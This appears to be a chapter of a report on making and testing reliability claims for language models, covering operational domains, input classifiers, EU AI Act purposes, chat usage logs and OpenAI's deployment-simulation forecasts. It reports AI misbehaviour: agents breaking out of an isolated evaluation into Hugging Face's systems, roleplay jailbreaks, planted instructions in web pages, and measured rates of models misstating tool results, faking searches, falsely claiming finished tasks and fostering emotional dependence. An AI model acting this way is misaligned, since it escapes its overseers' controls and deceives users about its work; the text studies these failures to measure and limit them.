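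### Safety of the model and safety in its context

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain why AI developers and safety engineers often misunderstand each other on this question. Developers work upstream, assessing a model's capabilities largely without regard to where anyone will use it. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets thresholds for capabilities such as automating cyber-attacks. Safety engineers work downstream, assessing a product in its place of use. In a care home, a humanoid robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they begin work.

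Engineers sometimes try to assess a component without knowing how it will be used. The car industry's safety standard allows this and calls the component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that such assessments are difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and both front wheels, or to the rear wheels alone. Analysing all the arrangements was harder than analysing one real design. A language model has far more possible uses than this motor.

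The missing context also makes test results hard to interpret. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreak success rates in tests are in the tens of percent, while safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations. They don't call the gap unacceptable, because that depends on how the model is used.

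They hope that upstream work can identify general kinds of failure that downstream engineers can then check for in specific products. One is distributional shift, when a system meets data unlike its training data. An engineer would ask, for example, whether a car developed for French roads will misread German signs. They present this as a direction for research. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) bases a more detailed plan on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The British defence standard it quotes requires such an argument for "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The paper places the argument about a general-purpose model inside a larger case for the whole system and its setting.

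Upstream tests depend on more context than they seem to. Habli and colleagues discuss a capability that Google DeepMind describes as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. That description includes a kind of user and a goal, and Habli and colleagues suggest that the model might serve as a public knowledge source or search tool. A test for this capability therefore has a small domain, which its designers could write down.

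Defining the application may not be enough, however. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) discuss safety-critical systems that already contain general-purpose models, such as clinical assistants and programs that explain an automated car's decisions while it drives. They warn that the way developers build these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are limited to specific contexts. A hospital can specify exactly which patients and questions its assistant is for, but still depend on a closed model that another company built without that hospital in mind.

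### A billing assistant, an open chat service and an agent

Khlaaf's approach works best for a narrow service like the billing assistant in Zhao's example. The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account, answers billing questions, and can recommend handing the case to a human. It cannot act on accounts, so it can't issue a wrong refund, but it can still wrongly tell a customer that a refund is on its way. The reliability claim includes a limit on failures and applies to a specified customer population and one version of the service, including its model, instructions, document retrieval, filters and permissions. The decision to accept the assistant holds only for a stated period and within stated limits on change.

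Even here, customers can type anything into the chat window. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test conversations are about something else, such as a threatened lawsuit or a broken router. The assistant fails in 12 of the 950 billing conversations, or 1.3%, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.0%, below Zhao's limit of 2.5%. It also gives bad advice in 15 of the other 50 conversations, when it should have handed them to a human. Counting all 1,000 conversations gives 27 failures, or 2.7%, so the company has to reject the assistant.

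These numbers are invented, but any company making such a claim has to make this choice. Leaving out the 50 conversations would be reasonable if a filter kept them from reaching the assistant. Otherwise, customers will keep having them, and the claim should treat recognising non-billing questions as part of the assistant's job. Zhao lists as an open research question whether a specification can be precise enough for independent assessors to construct equivalent units of assessment.

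An open chat service is much harder to fit into the scheme. Its application is roughly "help with whatever people ask", so assessing the risk of each intended use would require a very long series of assessments. A company could start with Khlaaf's 17 fields and split them further, but a conversation can move between fields. Someone may ask for help with a letter to an employer and reveal in the fourth message that the letter is about an illness. The company would have to decide whether the domain was legal help, health or office work, and might have to change its answer midway through the conversation.

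However finely a model's use is split into tasks, some use will be left over. Suppose a company has tested tasks that make up 90% of use and found a failure rate of 1%. If it knows nothing about the other 10%, the overall failure probability could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. More testing of the 90% won't narrow that range by much. The company can make progress by finding out what the other 10% consists of, or by blocking some of it.

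McDermid and colleagues distinguish direct use of a general-purpose model from specific products built on one. They think upstream and downstream analysis need to be connected only for the products, and they suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on direct uses. This division of labour is sensible, but an open chat service still lacks the context that downstream analysis depends on.

An agent that can browse the web and run code also has an open-ended task description, and its surroundings vary. A web page it reads can contain anything, including instructions that somebody planted for the agent. But its operator can precisely describe part of its domain, such as which websites it may open, which folders it may change, and whether it may send email or spend money. A program can check an address against a list of permitted ones without judging what a message means.

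Permissions are therefore a more promising boundary for an agent than topics, because they limit the harm a bad outcome can do and give a tester a definite environment to reproduce. They also limit harm in the case of the billing assistant, which can't act on accounts however the model behaves. But permissions don't make an agent reliable, since one that may edit only a single folder can still ruin everything in it, and they don't specify what tasks people will give it.

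### Keeping a system inside its domain

A domain supports a reliability claim only if the system stays inside it or somebody counts what happens outside. For automated vehicles, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers may assure a system only for specific domains and require it to disengage everywhere else. The vehicle's perception must then be able to tell whether it is in a permitted domain. They also suggest dividing driving into very small domains, each with its own backup, and using a detector to recognise the current situation and select the backup. In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might be cameras that look further ahead and slow the vehicle. They prefer backups that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods, without machine learning.

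Today's cars do not fully meet this ideal, and its weak point is perception. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a vision system that can't detect white trucks against clouds. It builds a picture of the road without such trucks and predicts that none will appear, and its sensors keep confirming the prediction until the car hits one. A car that similarly failed to detect some kind of bad weather would not detect that it had left its domain.

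Chat services rely on looser controls than a car's detector. A usage policy lists the purposes the company forbids, but it stops only people who read it and comply, unless the company finds the others and closes their accounts. An input classifier, usually a separate model, scores incoming messages and can block them. The chat model may also refuse requests that its developer trained it to decline, but these refusals come from the same model whose mistakes they are supposed to prevent. Mock and colleagues note that users have got around the filters of common models by asking the models to answer as a particular character.

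A classifier adds a separate check, but it can let out-of-domain messages through and block legitimate ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 messages fall outside the domain, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It stops 950 out-of-domain messages and misses 50. It also blocks 1,980 legitimate messages, which make up about two thirds of everything it blocks. Some of the people wrongly blocked will rephrase and try again, which changes the profile the company wanted to measure. A classifier may also fail on the same messages as the chat model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so engineers shouldn't treat them as independent safeguards.

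There is a deeper difficulty with boundaries drawn around purposes. A camera can see heavy rain, at least in principle, but a message often doesn't reveal why somebody sent it. A question about which household cleaners produce poisonous gas looks the same whether it comes from a careful parent or from someone planning harm. In such cases even a perfect classifier of text couldn't tell whether the use is permitted. (Deliberate attackers raise further problems, because they adapt to whatever the classifier does.)

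Stopping is also less clearly safe in a chat than on the road. An automated car that can't continue should at least slow down and pull over, though a stationary car can be dangerous too. A billing assistant does little harm by refusing to give a cake recipe, but a bare refusal could be the most harmful reply to someone describing chest pains. The domain specification should therefore cover how the system responds to requests outside the domain, such as by referring people to a human or giving an emergency number.

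An agent can leave its domain by its own actions, as a car can, but it can also write programs that might get it past a barrier. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. An operator therefore has to enforce permissions outside the model, through separate accounts, network rules and restricted environments, and test whether those barriers hold. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a similar conventional guard workable for a vehicle confined to a fenced area. But an agent can try many ways round its guard, and the commands it uses to cross the boundary may each look like ordinary work.

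### Purpose and misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a legal counterpart to the operational domain, which it calls a system's intended purpose. This is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

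Both terms matter most for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must evaluate the risks under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the purpose. This covers more than a driving domain does, because it includes some uses just outside the intended purpose. If managers will predictably also use an applicant-screening tool to rank existing staff, the provider must assess that use too. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a provider needs a rough idea of how often harm would occur, but the Act doesn't prescribe an operational profile or a method for estimating one.

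Zhao's billing assistant would probably not have these duties. Mock and colleagues, describing the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, place customer-support chatbots in a lower-risk class that mainly has to meet transparency obligations. The billing assistant's operator would therefore be writing a precise reliability claim voluntarily.

General-purpose models don't fit into classes based on purpose. Mock and colleagues explain that the draft's requirements for high-risk applications can't apply directly to such models, because testers can assess those requirements only in a specific application. The draft therefore listed separate duties for general-purpose models, as does the adopted Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to fit into many downstream systems. The developer must document the model, including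 its intended tasks and acceptable use policy, and must tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. Models that pose systemic risk carry further duties, including evaluation with adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These are upstream rules in McDermid's sense, because they depend on what a model can do, and a developer can comply with them without knowing how often people will use the model for any particular task.

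An open chat service falls between a model and a specialised product. Mock and colleagues read the 2023 draft as assigning a purpose to a foundation model as soon as a company offers it to end users as a chatbot, though they add that this application may still be very broad. A service can therefore have an intended purpose in law that excludes hardly any input. The adopted Act deals with some of this breadth by transferring the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who sets up an ordinary chat service to rank job applicants may then have to state that purpose, evaluate its risks and test for it, although another company trained the model and has most of the information about how it behaves.

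## Usage logs as a sample of future inputs

Chat providers store most of the messages they receive, and these logs are the obvious source of data for an operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider OpenAI's 2025 report on ChatGPT the most comprehensive data on how people use that service, and liken it to an operational profile. Anthropic publishes similar reports about its model Claude, and researchers outside the companies use a few public collections of chats.

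### From stored messages to shares of use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one random user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025. No one on the team read the messages. A program removed names and other identifying details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then classified each message into one of 24 categories. The model was also given up to ten preceding messages, since a message like "10 more" means nothing alone. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics and counted the messages in each, weighting each day in proportion to its traffic.

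The estimated share of task group j is n_j/n, where n_j is the number of the n sampled messages that fall into the group. Its margin of error is about 1.96 · √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the share. Computer programming made up 4.2% of the 1.1 million sampled messages, so its margin is about 0.04 percentage points, or slightly more because of the weighting. Sampling error is therefore negligible for any common use, and most of the uncertainty comes from whose messages are in the log and how they are sorted into groups.

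The ChatGPT study sampled one message per conversation and weighted the messages to correct for daily traffic but not for conversation length. Its "shares of messages" are therefore probably closer to shares of conversations. Uses that tend to involve long conversations would have larger shares if the study had sampled messages uniformly, as Williams and colleagues do.

Removing personal details also changes the text. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) compares seven collections of conversations with language models. In one, 28.2% of the conversations contained placeholders for names, and in another, half contained a placeholder of some kind. A developer who sends such messages to a new model tests it on text that no user typed, though the placeholders hardly matter for counting topics.

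### The main logs

OpenAI's sample comes from ChatGPT's consumer plans, which carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. The largest topic is Practical Guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas for projects.

Anthropic studies Claude conversations with Clio, which uses automated classifiers to sort them into thousands of topics. Chatterji and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers checked the results by hand on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 random ones. The company uses its privacy-preserving analysis for the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) classifies conversations by what Claude produced, such as an explanation, a document or an app. Its main results cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

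WildChat is the best-known public collection. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that its collectors offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to users who agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations. Fewer than half of the conversations are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration of the model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median length of two turns for both collections. About 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled consist of a single greeting.

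*State of AI* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. The paper measures usage in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, so one long request can count as much as hundreds of short ones.

| Log | Size and period | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | 1.1 million messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | Practical Guidance 29%, Seeking Information 24%, Writing 24% (mid-2025) |
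| Claude, chat and Cowork | Continuous sample, spring 2026 | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | Mostly short chats |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About a million conversations | Mostly short chats |
| OpenRouter | 100 trillion tokens | Roleplay and programming |

A tester who uses shares like these as weights in a failure probability must assume that the logged users resemble the users the claim is about, that the sorting is accurate, that future use will resemble past use, and that people will use the new model as they used the old one. The logs contain some evidence on each assumption.

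### Users and conversations missing from the log

Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, said they were under 18, or were not logged in. They also left out deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business and university plans. Williams and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT traffic from August 2025 to March 2026, also excluded employees' conversations and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history.

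Their samples can't show how the excluded conversations differ from the others. People may be more likely to delete a conversation, or to open a temporary one, when it concerns their health, their debts or something illegal. If so, the log underrepresents some of the uses in which a bad answer would do the most harm. Leaving out banned accounts probably removes some deliberate misuse too. *Invisible failures* also drops conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable from WildChat. That suits a study of ordinary use, but a failure rate from the remaining conversations would not cover all traffic to an open chat service.

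Missing traffic matters only if the claim covers it. A claim about ChatGPT's consumer plans doesn't need data from companies, but a claim about everything people do with the underlying model does. Many companies send text to a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs use it. If m is the share of all traffic missing from the log, then

true share = (1 − m) · share in the log + m · share in the missing traffic

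If a log misses 20% of traffic and a third of that missing traffic is programming, programming's overall share is 0.8 × 4.2% + 0.2 × 33% = 10%, more than twice its 4.2% share in the log. The 20% is hypothetical, but logged and missing traffic can differ this much. Roleplay is one of the two dominant uses on OpenRouter, while games and roleplay account for 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Counting tokens instead of messages could explain part of that gap, because roleplay sessions are often long.

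Users who volunteer their conversations may also differ. *ShareChat* (2025) sorted conversations that people had chosen to publish from five chatbots, using 24 categories with some of the same group names as OpenAI's. Among the ChatGPT conversations, 34.2% were Seeking Information and around 10% were Writing. In OpenAI's log for the year to July 2025, Seeking Information never exceeded about 24%, and Writing never fell much below 24%. People may be more likely to publish an interesting answer than a rewritten email. However, *ShareChat* used a smaller model for the sorting, which matched human labels 82% of the time, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

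Privacy rules also remove detail. Chatterji and colleagues linked some users to their occupations through an outside company, which released a figure only if it covered at least 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would be counted only in a broader group such as medical professionals. The researchers could rank just one kind of work activity in work-related messages from people in legal occupations, and they omitted farming, fishing and forestry from the rankings.

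This loss matters more for stricter claims. If the suppressed groups make up 0.1% of use, they can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability. A company with a failure limit of 2.5% can usually ignore that. A company that wants to show fewer than one severe failure in 100,000 conversations can't, because a 1% severe failure rate in those groups would be enough to reach that limit. An internal team might be able to keep finer counts, but outside auditors have to work with the published ones.

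### Errors in sorting

To check their classifiers, Chatterji and colleagues had people label messages from WildChat, since nobody on the team was allowed to read ChatGPT's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On 149 messages, the classifier for the seven topics scored 0.56 against the label that most annotators chose, while two human annotators scored 0.47 against each other. For deciding whether a message was work-related, the classifier scored 0.83 and the human annotators 0.66.

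The classifier is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but the low agreement among humans suggests that some messages have no single correct topic. Most of the disagreements were between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. The classifier assigned fewer messages to Seeking Information and more to Practical Guidance than the annotators did, so a tester could reasonably trust the sum of the two shares more than either one. This assumes that the classifier makes similar mistakes on messages from ChatGPT's users, who may write differently from WildChat's volunteers.

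Small groups are more vulnerable. The classifier assigned 1.9% of ChatGPT messages to Relationships and Personal Reflection. Suppose that it recognises 80% of such messages and wrongly adds a fraction f of all the others. The true share w then satisfies

1.9% = 0.8 · w + f · (1 − w), so w = (1.9% − f) / (0.8 − f)

If the false-positive rate f is zero, the true share is 2.4%, but if f is 1%, the true share is 1.1%. A check of 149 messages is too small to distinguish these cases, because a classifier with f = 1% would produce one or two false positives on average and none in about one check out of five. To correct the share of a rare group, a company would need thousands of labelled messages, or a sample that deliberately includes many messages near the classifier's boundary for people to label.

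Accurate sorting also leaves differences within each group. Suh and Chang tested this by training a program to predict which collection a conversation came from. They kept only English conversations, deleted the placeholders and hid the assistant's replies, so the program had to rely on what users wrote. It chose correctly among WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and *ShareChat* 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With only the first message, it was correct 68.8% of the time.

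One study selected subsets of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up behaviour and lengths. This matching reduced the accuracy of telling the two apart only from 78.7% to 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two logs can therefore have identical shares for every task group and still contain noticeably different messages. A failure rate measured on WildChat's programming questions may not hold for programming questions on another service, so it is risky to weight one service's test results by another service's task shares. But the study did not measure failures, and some of the differences could be habits of phrasing that don't affect whether a model answers correctly.

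### The same messages under different schemes

Chatterji and colleagues sorted the messages from their ChatGPT log in several ways, so readers can compare classification schemes on the same users and period. The schemes give three different estimates of how often people ask ChatGPT for information.

| Scheme | Closest category | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Seeking Information | 14% in July 2024, 24% a year later |
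| Work activity | Getting Information | 19.3% |
| What the user wants from the reply | Asking | 49% |

The spread comes from how the categories are defined. Under the topic scheme, "What is regenerative agriculture?" counts as Seeking Information, but "How do black holes work?" counts as tutoring, which is part of Practical Guidance. A question about how to say something in Hindi counts as Writing because it asks for a translation. All three are plausibly Asking. A request that the chatbot act as the user's girlfriend counts as Games and Role Play, so the 1.9% for Relationships and Personal Reflection leaves out some of what other researchers would call companionship.

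The choice of category matters when a tester takes the shares from one source and the failure rates from another. If a model fails on 10% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, these failures add 1.9 percentage points to the overall failure probability at a weight of 19.3%, and 4.9 points at a weight of 49%. Each figure is right only if the test questions resemble the messages in the category that supplied the weight.

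A scheme can also lack the categories that matter for safety. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, started from OpenAI's 24 categories but needed a second round of sorting. OpenAI's scheme puts skincare routines and questions about depression in a single category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and it doesn't separate legal and financial advice from other how-to questions. If the model fails much more often on questions about depression than on questions about skincare, the failure rate of the combined category depends on their proportions, which the published shares don't show.

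The best-known disagreement between companies, over the share of use that is programming, seems to come more from denominators and users than from classification schemes. Chatterji and colleagues compared their figure of 4.2% for programming with a 2025 Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations were about coding. The Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task, whereas only about a third of the ChatGPT sample was work-related. Even if every programming message in that sample was for work, programming would make up only about 13% of its work-related messages. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects different users, as Chatterji and colleagues also suspect. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of Claude users, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans.

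Companies don't report comparable usage figures even when they start from the same catalogue of work. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all used a language model to match conversations to an American government catalogue. Anthropic matched them to individual tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI matched them to broader activities, and OpenAI reported its results at an even broader level. Each company also chose its own model for the matching.

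### How quickly the mix changes

In a single year, Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and Technical Help from 12% to about 5%, while Seeking Information and Multimedia grew. A shift like this could change a model's overall failure probability even if the model stayed the same, provided its failure rate differs by topic.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 | Invented failure rate | Contribution 2024 | Contribution 2025 |
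|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 2% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | 3% | 0.42% | 0.72% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 1% | 0.36% | 0.24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% | 6% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 8% | 0.16% | 0.56% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% | 2% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Total | | | | 2.38% | 2.62% |

The total failure rate rises only slightly, because Technical Help shrinks while Multimedia grows, but that would still be enough to take the model from below a 2.5% limit to above it. The mix of failures changes much more than the total. Daily traffic also grew almost sixfold over roughly the same period, so the number of Multimedia messages and the number of failures in them would both have risen about twentyfold.

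Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues found that this was mainly because existing users changed what they did. A company therefore can't avoid such shifts by following one fixed group of customers.

Use also varies within a week. In Anthropic's continuous sample, personal use made up around 35% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later.

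Earlier editions of the Economic Index could not capture such swings because each sampled only seven days. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A sample that large gives very precise shares for that week, but quite possibly the wrong weight for tax questions in April. If an assistant is unreliable on tax, its users will encounter most of those failures within a few days.

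A longer window includes more seasons but also more outdated use. Williams and colleagues chose a long window for their forecasts and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. They had found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates changed more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. They warn that OpenAI also changed the model's instructions during these periods, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation. One compromise would be to use recent traffic for the general mix and the same weeks of earlier years for seasonal topics, though ChatGPT is too new to have many earlier years of data.

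### New features and new ways of working

A provider usually wants the profile for a model that nobody has used yet. The model's answers affect later messages, and its new features can change what people ask for in the first place.

OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's image generator on 25 March 2025, and the share of Multimedia messages spiked in April. The share then fell but stayed well above its earlier level. A profile from before the release would have given images too little weight, and one from the first few weeks afterwards would have given them too much. The log contained no warning of either error, because it can't record how often people would use a feature they don't yet have.

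People can also move a use to products that the log doesn't cover. Chatterji and colleagues think that Technical Help may have declined in ChatGPT because programmers moved to coding agents and to tools that use the API. Someone who saw only the consumer log might conclude that programming was becoming less important, even though it was growing quickly elsewhere.

Agents change the form of a request as well as its subject. In the June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single instruction from a person. Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same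 kinds of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code users also choose stronger models, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet.

A chat log is therefore a poor source of inputs for an agent, even if it contains the right tasks in the right proportions. The 13 messages in a chat include corrections that the writer made after seeing a draft. An agent working from one instruction has to make those choices itself, and a failure early on may go unnoticed until the end. (Public chat collections are also weakest at predicting the failures most connected with agents.)

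A record of what people typed also leaves out the files, tools and permissions that belong in an agent's profile. Williams and colleagues drew about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's employee traffic, using only the part for which they had the complete state of the code. Employees of an AI company probably give an agent different tasks and wider permissions than most customers do, and the runs whose code state OpenAI could recover may differ from the rest.

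## Forecasting failure rates by replaying logged conversations

A developer can also test a model before anyone uses it by sending it logged messages and counting the bad replies. Common requests appear in the log more often than rare ones, so the share of bad replies estimates the failure probability without task groups or weights. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

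### From a log to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample prefixes uniformly from recent traffic.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the catalogue, fix a grader for each kind, and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
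5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from GPT-5.2's traffic. The catalogue had eleven categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to work on something in the background. The graders were instances of an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions. For misaligned behaviour, they also read GPT-5.4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies.

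Because OpenAI uses the same graders for the forecast and the outcome, a difference between the two doesn't come from a change in how it counts failures. But a close match doesn't show that the graders are right. If a grader missed half of all harassment both before and after the release, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both were half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The main results for GPT-5.4 therefore use forecasts made after the release but before the team had seen the real rates. The results for earlier models are retrospective.

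### Which failures become more common

In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a category would become more or less common, compared with 54% for OpenAI's established test. That test consists of difficult prompts from real traffic on which earlier models had misbehaved.

These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The difficult prompts cover only nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three model changes. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them.

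| Cases | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold (13) | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without extremism (10) | 9 | 7 |
| All (27) | 20 | 16 |

Extremism accounts for three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts. No model gave an unsafe reply to any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate moved up and down. This is a weakness of a fixed set of difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But the real rates were also very low: GPT-5.2's was 0.8 per 100,000, or about two replies in a sample of 200,000.

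A developer also learns the factor of 1.5 only after the release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the difficult prompts.

### Comparison with the old model's rates

A much simpler forecast assumes that every failure rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it.

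They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If p is the forecast rate and q is the share of replies that the graders later flagged, the score is

−[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher. If neither forecast were better, each difference in score could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Williams and colleagues went through all the possible combinations of signs, and in 66% of them the simulation did at least as well as it really had (p = 0.66). This doesn't show that the old rates are the better forecast, since a test on 20 categories could easily miss a modest advantage.

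Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show what happened.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

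The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly, while using the old rate as the forecast missed it completely. But the simulation also predicted that made-up facts would halve, and they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the score, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

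Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Any sensible forecast will correlate strongly, because some categories are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. Error can be measured as the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so that a perfect forecast scores 1. The median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest was 21 for the simulation and 5 for the old rates.

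The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before a release, a developer has only the forecast and the old rate, and so doesn't know which rates will change. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of these categories and in the opposite direction in the other three, which included calculator hacking.

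The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, forecasting the rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this result is fragile. Williams and colleagues corrected two input errors after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. The corrections counted against the simulation. One replaced a mistyped rate of 74 for GPT-5.2's made-up facts with 267.7, which made the old rates a much better forecast. The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

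### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used their comparison of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes and on its own. Let A be the simulated failure rate on the old prefixes and B the rate on the new ones. Then

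forecast ÷ real rate = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ real rate)

because the forecast is A. The model and the set-up are the same in A and B, so A ÷ B reflects only the change in prefixes. In B ÷ real rate, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so what remains is the difference between the simulation and the real service. The two factors can cancel. If old prefixes double a rate and an unrealistic set-up halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

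Since A and B never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5, and the error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, the set-up must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a simulated web search may not return what the user would have received.

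The input distribution still matters, because an operational profile covers conditions as well as messages, and web search results are among the conditions under which a model has to answer. The experiment shows that OpenAI reproduced what users typed much better than it reproduced everything else. A factor of 2.5 can also be decisive, since it would raise a failure rate of 1%, comfortably within the limit for Zhao's billing assistant, to 2.5%, which only just reaches that limit.

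OpenAI has since changed how it makes forecasts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's prefixes and compared the two simulated rates. If the set-up distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out. This approach predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of having finished a task would fall by about 30%. OpenAI treats a change as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten categories with no real change will look significant.

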